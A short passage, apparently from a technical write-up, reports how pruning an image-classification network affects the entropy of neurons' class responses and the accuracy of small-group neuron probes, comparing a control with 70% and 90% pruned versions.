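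One can also measure the same network before and after pruning, as *TAPIOCA* did for layers. Zhang used entropy to calculate how widely each neuron's responses were spread over the 1,000 classes. In the original network, the average entropy was equivalent to responding equally to about 25 classes. This number was about 30 in the unpruned control, 30 after 70% pruning and 45 after 90%. But with retraining that imitated the original's outputs, 70% pruning raised it to about 35, so the effect of pruning on this measure depends on how the network is retrained.

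Zhang also trained probes on small groups of neurons. In the early layers, probes using eight neurons scored 0.884 for the control and 0.880 after 70% pruning, where 0.5 is chance. After pruning, the class was about as easy to decode from a few neurons as before, and the circuits that produced the decision were no smaller.
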